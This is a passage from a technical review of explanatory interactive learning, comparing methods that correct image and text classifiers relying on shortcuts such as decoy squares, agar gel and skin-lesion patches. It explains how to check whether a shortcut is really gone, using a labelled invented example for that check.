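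The masks were also perfect, so Friedrich and colleagues tested three kinds of poor feedback. Incomplete masks covered half of the correct region. Arbitrary masks marked a small rectangle at the picture's edge, which contained neither the square nor the object. Empty masks marked nothing. The table gives the change in accuracy on the clothing pictures, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network.

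| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-reasons loss | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Grad-CAM version | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 | +0.5 |
| Right for Better Reasons | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 | +1.4 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 | +6.0 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete feedback is nearly as good as correct feedback. That is fair for the digits, except with counterexamples and the Grad-CAM version, but too favorable for the clothing pictures. There, counterexamples lost most of their benefit because half of each square stayed in the altered copies, and its shade still indicated the type of garment.

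Arbitrary masks should make no difference, since they contain no information about the shortcut. But they ruined the network when used with Right for Better Reasons. With CDEP, they produced two-thirds of the gain from correct masks on the clothing pictures and almost all of it on the digits (17.8 of 18.2 points). Much of CDEP's improvement in this test therefore came from something other than the correction, so Friedrich and colleagues question the method's reliability.

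HINT's results on the clothing pictures are also strange, because half a mask improved them by 21 points while a whole mask didn't improve them at all. The failure with the whole mask may have more to do with how the network was trained than with the idea of rewarding relevant regions.

Few other XIL experiments include a check of this kind. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* does include one. In its method, a teacher compares an image with a generated variant and decides whether to add the variant to the training data. The teacher is a network trained on data without the shortcut in most of the experiments, and a person in some. As the check, a "random teacher" accepts or rejects variants by chance, so any gain it produces comes from the additional data rather than the teacher's judgement.

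The right-reasons loss needed a few dozen masks to stop the model from relying on the squares, while training on counterexamples took considerably more corrections. When Friedrich and colleagues introduced the corrections late in training, every method except CDEP and Right for Better Reasons recovered.

Correction can also reduce a model's reliance on words planted in text. Rieger and colleagues inserted "text" into every positive film review in a training set and "video" into every negative one. A network trained on these reviews scored 56.6% on unaltered reviews, not far above guessing, and CDEP raised this to 75.4%. When "the" and "a" served as the signal, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. With "he" and "she" as the signal, accuracy on sentences containing those words rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

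These signals are easier to correct because each occupies its own pixels or words, which a mask or a simple rule can pick out. But on CLEVR-Hans3, where the misleading colour belonged to the relevant object, correcting the saliency maps hardly changed accuracy.

### The gel under the leaves

The shortcut in the sugar beet images arose unintentionally. Schramowski and colleagues cut discs 2 cm wide from healthy leaves and from leaves they had inoculated with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. They recorded each disc on five consecutive days. After discarding a few faulty samples, they had 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of inoculated ones. Healthy leaves make up 21% of the images; the paper gives 26%, which matches the ratio of healthy to inoculated images. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots.

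The images of each disc were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so a network could not score well by recognizing individual discs. It could still use the gel, however. The team measured the light reflected by the gel and found that it differed between healthy and inoculated samples, so the network had learned a real difference, but one that is not useful outside the laboratory.

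The original test images contain the gel, so testing on them cannot show whether a correction helps. Schramowski and colleagues therefore made two altered test sets by replacing everything around the leaf with a uniform background. The table gives the hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing scores 50%.

| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
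|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the background areas | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole images | 50 | 82 |

Correction lowered the score by 4 points where the gel was still informative and raised it by 6 or 32 points where it wasn't. The size of the benefit evidently depends a lot on the replacement background. A uniform background is unlike anything in the training data, which alone may have lowered the uncorrected network's score. A network that ignored the background completely would score the same on all three sets, but the corrected network's score fell from 95% to between 82% and 87%. It may still have used the gel a little, or the unfamiliar edge between leaf and background may have interfered with how it processed the leaf.

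To judge the network's reasons after the correction, the researchers grouped the Grad-CAM maps of the test images by similarity, as in spectral relevance analysis. Before the correction, the maps fell into two groups. Those for healthy samples highlighted large areas of the leaf, and those for inoculated samples highlighted the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. After the correction, the maps for healthy samples covered nearly the whole leaf, and those for inoculated samples often highlighted the spots.

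These maps are not fully independent evidence, because the correction penalized gradients at the same layer Grad-CAM uses and the researchers chose λ by looking at the resulting explanations. The test with replaced backgrounds is more convincing because it measures the model's predictions.

The same paper describes a correction for the horse photographs with source tags. On a dataset with five kinds of object, masking the tag removed it from the saliency maps, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Horse photographs in the test set also have tags, so accuracy may have fallen because the network lost a useful shortcut, some legitimate evidence, or both.

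### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Researchers have done more work on a shortcut in photographs of skin lesions. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes the images, and the version that Rieger and colleagues used has 19,372 benign lesions and 2,282 malignant ones. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the malignant images do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer.

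A program, rather than a user, marked the patches. It divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour was far from that of light skin. CDEP then penalized any contribution from these regions to the model's prediction. The table gives results on test images without patches and on all test images. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one.

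| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP scored best on every measure, but only slightly better than ordinary training, and leaving out the patched images gave about half the improvement. Rieger and colleagues conclude from the third row that penalizing gradients prevents the network from learning relevant features. Friedrich and colleagues' results on ISIC images make this less certain. They also trained in batches of 16 with a gradient penalty, and accuracy on images without patches barely changed (88.1% against 88.4%).

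None of the six methods Friedrich and colleagues tested raised accuracy on those images. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that called every lesion benign would score around 80%. A second test set gives a better measure of reliance on patches. Its benign images all have patches, and its malignant images are the same as before. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Benign images with patches | Benign images without | Difference |
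|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.0 | 88.4 | 4.6 |
| Right-reasons loss | 94.2 | 88.1 | 6.1 |
| Grad-CAM version | 92.3 | 88.4 | 3.9 |
| Right for Better Reasons | 94.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 |
| CDEP | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| HINT | 92.8 | 87.7 | 5.1 |
| Counterexamples | 92.6 | 87.5 | 5.1 |

If a correction made the network ignore patches, the difference should shrink. It shrank slightly with two methods and grew with the other four, which is little evidence that the networks stopped using the patches. The difference need not fall to zero even if they did, because lesions photographed with a patch might be easier to classify for some other reason.

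Corrections look much more effective when judged by the model's explanations than by the difference between the two test sets. Friedrich and colleagues introduced a wrong-reason score, which is the share of the masked region that an explanation highlights. With the Grad-CAM version of the penalty, the score fell from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, but the difference between the test sets fell only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. When measured with LIME, the score fell from 63.6% to 34.7%. A method tends to lower the score more for the type of explanation it penalizes than for other types.

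Corrections lowered the wrong-reason score in 49 of the 54 comparisons that Friedrich and colleagues report, including some that measured it with explanation methods the penalty had not used. The other five contradict their statement that the score fell for every method on every dataset.

After the right-reasons loss had suppressed the patches, the saliency maps began to highlight the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about. If the networks switched from relying on the patches to relying on the corners, that would help explain why accuracy did not improve. The new highlights also suggest that natural images may need several rounds of correction, as the bird photographs did.

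Neither study tests the most dangerous mistake that a network relying on patches could make, which is to call a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. Rieger and colleagues found no photographs of malignant lesions with patches in the data, so no score on the original images can measure this error. Plumb and colleagues had to edit photographs to test for it.

### Men and women in everyday photographs

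Satriani and colleagues tried to remove a shortcut that has no single location, because networks that label people as male or female can use the room, the street or whatever the person is holding. They used 1,830 photographs from COCO, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female. They tested the background penalty described earlier, altered copies of the photographs, and both together, for 22 settings in all.

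Overlap in the table is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the highlighted region and the person's outline, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The middle two rows use altered copies alone, and the last row adds the penalty, using the built-in explanation.

| Setting | Overlap | Accuracy (%) | Errors on men / women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 74.6 | 46.2 / 53.8 |
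| Uncertain pictures, 1 copy each | 0.343 | 75.4 | 47.2 / 52.8 |
| Confident pictures, 5 copies each | 0.502 | 66.1 | 48.0 / 52.0 |
| Confident pictures, 1 copy each, with penalty | 0.463 | 74.9 | 46.8 / 53.2 |

The setting with the best overlap lost more than eight points of accuracy. On a test set of 257 pictures, the original network made about 65 mistakes, 30 on men and 35 on women. The corrected one made about 87, 42 on men and 45 on women. The split became more even because mistakes on men increased slightly more than mistakes on women. Satriani and colleagues see this as a sign of greater fairness, but the last column gives only each group's share of the mistakes, so it doesn't show that the network got worse at recognizing both.

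Only two of the 22 settings, in the second and fourth rows, beat the original accuracy, and their margins are tiny. On 257 pictures, a gain of 0.84 points is about two pictures, and 0.27 points is less than one. The gains may be even smaller, because accuracy may have been measured on only 118 pictures. The training, validation and test sets described in the paper add up to 1,712 pictures, 118 short of 1,830, and the percentages for the original network and the altered copies correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 118 but not out of 257. If so, the best setting classified 89 pictures correctly and the original network 88.

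The advantage of correcting confident predictions is more consistent. In all eight pairs of settings that included the penalty, correcting pictures the model classified confidently gave better overlap and higher accuracy than correcting those it was uncertain about. The differences in accuracy ranged from about 2.5 to 9 points. Any one of them could be chance, but it is less likely that all eight would point in the same direction by chance.

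With altered copies alone, pictures the network was confident about gave better overlap in all three pairs, but pictures it was uncertain about gave higher accuracy in all three. This may be because copies of uncertain pictures also train the network on people who are hard to classify, as ordinary active learning would, while copies of confident pictures mostly train it to ignore the background. More copies did not always improve overlap. With five copies of each uncertain picture, it dropped to 0.229, below that of the uncorrected network.

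### "Ignore this" and "focus here"

*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared two kinds of feedback on image classification. One tells the algorithm to ignore spurious features that the model relies on, and the other tells it to focus on valid features. The first led to more accurate predictions and explanations. The outlines in the gender study could have been used for either kind, since they separate a relevant region from an irrelevant one.

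This is consistent with HINT's failure on the decoy clothing, where a network rewarded for using the boot could also keep using the grey square.

HINT did almost as well as the penalties on the decoy digits. Friedrich and colleagues thought its saliency maps pointed to the lesion in the skin photographs more reliably than those of the right-reasons loss. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with text, marking relevant words helped or hurt depending on the training method, so how a program uses feedback can matter more than the kind of feedback.

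The two kinds also require different knowledge from the user. Someone can outline a bird without knowing what the model has learned, but can mark a spurious feature only after noticing it. People who miss a shortcut might still help the model by marking the object. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds, weighted by how certain the user is about each.

### Removing a known shortcut without explanations

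*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many methods for mitigating shortcuts require knowing about them beforehand, so detection has to come first. The alternatives below share this requirement with XIL, but they don't need explanations from the model.

One family of methods uses group labels, which record whether each training example contains the shortcut. Of the 200 pictures in the SPIRE example, 90 showed a tennis racket with a person and 10 showed a racket without one. Counting each of those 10 nine times during training balances the two groups without editing any pictures. But the network still has only 10 examples from which to learn what a racket looks like without a person, and it may memorize them.

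Reweighting also needs at least one example of every combination of label and shortcut. The skin data contain no malignant lesions with patches, so there are none to give more weight. Similarly, no boot in the decoy clothing training set has the shade reserved for bags. Penalties and counterexamples do not depend on such pictures, so explanation-based correction has a clear advantage when the shortcut and the label always occur together.

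Researchers who have directly compared correcting a model's explanations with changing its training data have often found similar results. Leaving patched skin images out of training did almost as well as CDEP and required only a list of those images, not masks of the patches. In classifying biographies as those of professors or nurses, SHIFT with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data.

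Another simple method is to remove the shortcut from the training images. In the leaf study, an ordinary network trained on images with the gel replaced by a uniform background scored 86% on test leaves with the same replacement, compared with 82% for the network corrected through its explanations. On the original images, with the gel in place, the ordinary network scored only 56%, while the corrected network scored 95%.

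Cleaning the images and correcting the network both require a mask of the leaf in every training image, so the choice between them depends on whether a program can also cut the leaf out of each new photograph. If it can, cleaning the images is simpler and guarantees that the gel has no influence. Otherwise, the corrected network is more practical because it needs masks only during training, though some of its 95% may still come from the gel.

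## Checking that the shortcut is gone

A better saliency map after a correction is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, because training rewarded the model for producing a better map. The model may still use the shortcut even if one explanation method no longer shows it. Accuracy on test data without the shortcut is better evidence, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to what the user marked.

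### Several explanation methods on one network

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) corrected networks on the decoy digits and examined each with four explanation methods. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on test digits with random squares and then the share of the square that each method highlighted.

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
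|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Right-reasons loss | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM version | 97.4 | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Right-reasons loss plus Grad-CAM version | 98.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29.6 |

The right-reasons loss penalizes input gradients. It reduced the scores for input gradients and the closely related Integrated Gradients to zero, but LIME still highlighted a third of the square. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network still relies on wrong reasons and that a low score from the explanation method used in training is not a suitable sign that the network has been repaired.

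The accuracy column complicates the first conclusion. A network trained on digits without squares also scores 98.8%, so the corrected network's predictions can hardly depend on the squares. The remaining highlights may be errors by Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME may highlight some of that corner for any network, so its score for a network that had never seen a square would help to settle this. With HINT, accuracy rose by almost 18 points even though the Grad-CAM score got worse. On this evidence, Grad-CAM and LIME scores alone don't prove whether a correction worked.

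Penalizing two explanation methods at once lowered most of the scores (last row). But accuracy on the decoy clothing was 86.9%, compared with 89.4% for the right-reasons loss alone. Using two methods also leaves fewer independent ones for the final check.

### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

Someone can also alter a model's explanations on purpose. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on loans by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradients of the score are these weights, so they expose the discrimination.

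The bank now adds a third input, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. It also adds this term to the score:

1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every real applicant, so it changes no decisions. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look trivial next to the two financial inputs. The discrimination can still be detected directly, because changing an applicant from female to male while keeping income and tax the same raises the score by 1.8, as before.

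The trick works because real data leave most of a model's behaviour undetermined. A clothing picture has 784 pixels, but realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways. Training determines how the model responds to those variations but not to other changes, and gradients measure its response to both. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data vary in d directions out of D, there is always another classifier that makes the same predictions on the data but has almost any chosen explanation. After scaling, the mean squared difference from the chosen explanation is at most d/D. If clothing pictures varied in 20 directions, for example, this limit would be 20/784, or about 0.03.

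They also did this with image networks, training a second network to match the first one's outputs while producing saliency maps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the maps closely resembled the target. A single altered network produced misleading maps with plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients, so a second explanation method from the same family is a poor check on the first.

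The loss they used has two parts, one for predictions and one for explanations, much like the losses in XIL. Someone correcting a shortcut isn't trying to deceive anyone, but training can still satisfy the explanation part in an easy way, such as by flattening the model's response only at the training examples.

Their remedy is to keep only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, with or without the trick. For colour photographs, estimating these directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The remedy may also work poorly on planted shortcuts. If every picture of a boot has a patch of the same shade, pictures of boots don't vary in that shade, so the remedy would discard the part of the explanation that shows the shortcut.

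### Accuracy gains from random regions

HINT's original results came from networks that answer questions about pictures. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) asked whether the gains came from people's choice of regions. They tested HINT and SCR, a similar method that penalizes a network if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. The dataset, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers in training and test, so a network that relies on the common training answers does badly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

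| Regions rewarded in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Random regions worked as well as the ones people had chosen, with no statistically significant differences. The versions of each method were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss simply made the networks rely less on which answers were common in training. This helps when those frequencies are misleading, but on an ordinary dataset, where the same answers are still common, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

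To test this idea, they dropped the regions and trained a network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside its normal training. Doing this on a fixed 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. Training with people's regions did make the explanations match the relevant regions more often than training with the other versions. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones.

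Two later papers defend the general approach. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained the network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be unsure when given only irrelevant ones, to give irrelevant regions no importance, and otherwise to rank regions as people do. On questions about computer-generated scenes, where the common answers differed between training and test, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions marked instead, it fell to 33.3%, so the choice of regions mattered here. The best method without human marks reached 39.1%, so the marks added nearly five points. HINT scored 38.0% on the same test.

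Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of good reasoning, such as accuracy on the relevant regions alone, predict how well a network will do when the common answers change. Ordinary test accuracy correlated with accuracy on the changed data at 0.863. Adding the reasoning measures did not improve the correlation, which was then 0.852. Explanations that agreed with people's marks were associated with correct answers only when the explanations also reflected what the network was using.

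The second defence is that the experiments were unfair. These networks receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the list contained everything needed to answer in only 30% of the training questions it used. If the detector misses a cow, rewarding the network for using that part of the picture teaches it nothing about cows. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions whose relevant objects had all been detected. When the common answers differed from those in training, accuracy was 62.5% without human marks, 64.2% with HINT and 68.8% with VisFIS.

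Better data therefore make human marks more useful, though HINT's gain was still small. Neither reply explains the eight-point gain that random regions produced on VQA-CPv2. CDEP's gains from arbitrary masks on the decoy clothing pose the same problem. Without a random control, researchers could not have distinguished these gains from a successful correction.

### Present, randomized and reversed

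Changing the shortcut in the test data directly tests whether a model's predictions depend on it. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes a design with three test sets. The researchers marked some training images with a short line, red for one class and blue for the other. One test set kept the same colors for each class, one had no lines, and one swapped the colors.

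The reversed set is the most revealing, because in a randomized set some shortcuts still point to the right answer. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) uses a reversed set for chest X-rays, with a different symbol for each of five labels. In one test set, each label's symbol appears on every image with that label, and in the other, it appears on every image without that label. A model that depends heavily on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

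Partial reliance on a shortcut is harder to detect. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), researchers put watermarks on varying shares of the zebra images in a training set. Once about 15% of the images had a watermark, a summary of many saliency maps clearly highlighted it, although the network still used features such as the eyes. So explanations remain useful as an early warning, particularly when training has not penalized the explanations themselves.

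Average test accuracy can also hide a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the test data into groups by label and shortcut and reported accuracy on the worst group. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. With much stronger weight decay, the average fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

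### A second shortcut in place of the first

Even worst-group accuracy can improve while a model starts to rely more on another shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many points accuracy falls when one or both of these cues don't match the car. The second row is for a network trained to do well on its worst group, with groups defined only by background.

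| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Corrected for background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |

The correction reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong object. Accuracy on the hardest pictures, where both the background and the object are wrong, rose from about 29% to about 40%, so a test on these pictures alone would have shown an improvement. Across the four methods that Li and colleagues trained with only background labels, the drop from a wrong object grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2.

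None of these methods corrected explanations, but replacement shortcuts have also appeared in XIL, as in the bird photographs. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image models rely more on some shortcuts than on others, and that accuracy with several shortcuts often falls between the accuracies for each one alone. Removing only a weak shortcut, such as a watermark, could therefore leave the model more dependent on a strong one, such as the background. For language models that learn from examples in the prompt, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the interaction between shortcuts as a topic for future research.

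### The full check, with invented figures

Suppose a network distinguishes horses from cows, and 95% of the horse photographs in its training data have a source tag, compared with 5% of the cow photographs. Two teams correct the network with the same masks but different training methods. One method repairs the network, and the other only makes it look repaired. To test the networks, the teams have 1,000 untagged photographs of each animal and a program that adds the tag. The figures in the table are invented, and all are percentages except the last row, which is in percentage points.

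| Invented result | Uncorrected | Repaired | Only looks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, horses with tag | 99 | 93 | 96 |
| Accuracy, cows without tag | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| Accuracy, horses without tag | 62 | 91 | 81 |
| Accuracy, cows with tag | 54 | 89 | 65 |
| Tag highlighted, method used in training | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Tag highlighted, another method | 55 | 9 | 41 |
| Accuracy with random tags, after training on random masks | – | 79 | 83 |
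| Drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds | 6 | 8 | 17 |

1. **Test with the tag present, randomized and reversed.** The first two rows average to the accuracy with the tag present, the next two to the accuracy with it reversed, and all four to the accuracy with random tags. The uncorrected network scores 98%, 78% and 58% in that order (present, random, reversed). The repaired one scores 93%, 91.5% and 90%, and the other 95%, 84% and 73%. If the reversed score were clearly higher than the first, the correction would have gone too far, and the network would be counting the tag as evidence against a horse.

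2. **Report the worst group.** For all three networks this is cows with a tag, at 54%, 89% and 65%. With 1,000 photographs, a figure near 90% has a margin of error of about two points. With 50 photographs the margin would be eight, so small groups need more test data.

3. **Use an explanation method that played no part in training.** The method used in training slightly favours the wrong network. The other method highlights 9% of the tag in the repaired network and 41% in the other. The teams should also apply it to a network trained without tags. If that gives 8%, the repaired network's 9% is probably noise.

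4. **Repeat the training with random masks.** The masks should have the same number and size as the real ones, and the team should put as much effort into tuning. With random tags, the repaired network gained 13.5 points over the uncorrected one, and random masks gained only one. The other network gained six points, but random masks gained five, so its improvement owes little to what the user marked.

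5. **Look for a second shortcut.** Most of the horses are in fields and most of the cows in barns, so the teams test untagged photographs with the backgrounds exchanged. The repaired network loses 8 points, close to the original 6. The other loses 17, so it now relies much more on the background. For shortcuts that nobody suspects, the teams can group the new saliency maps and look for patterns that were absent before.

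The second team's correction would have looked successful if the team had reported only the results from its own explanation method and the accuracy with random tags. The highlighted share of the tag fell from 60% to 1%, and accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. The team now has to correct the model's use of both the tag and the background, then repeat all five checks on both, because suppressing either one could increase reliance on the other.
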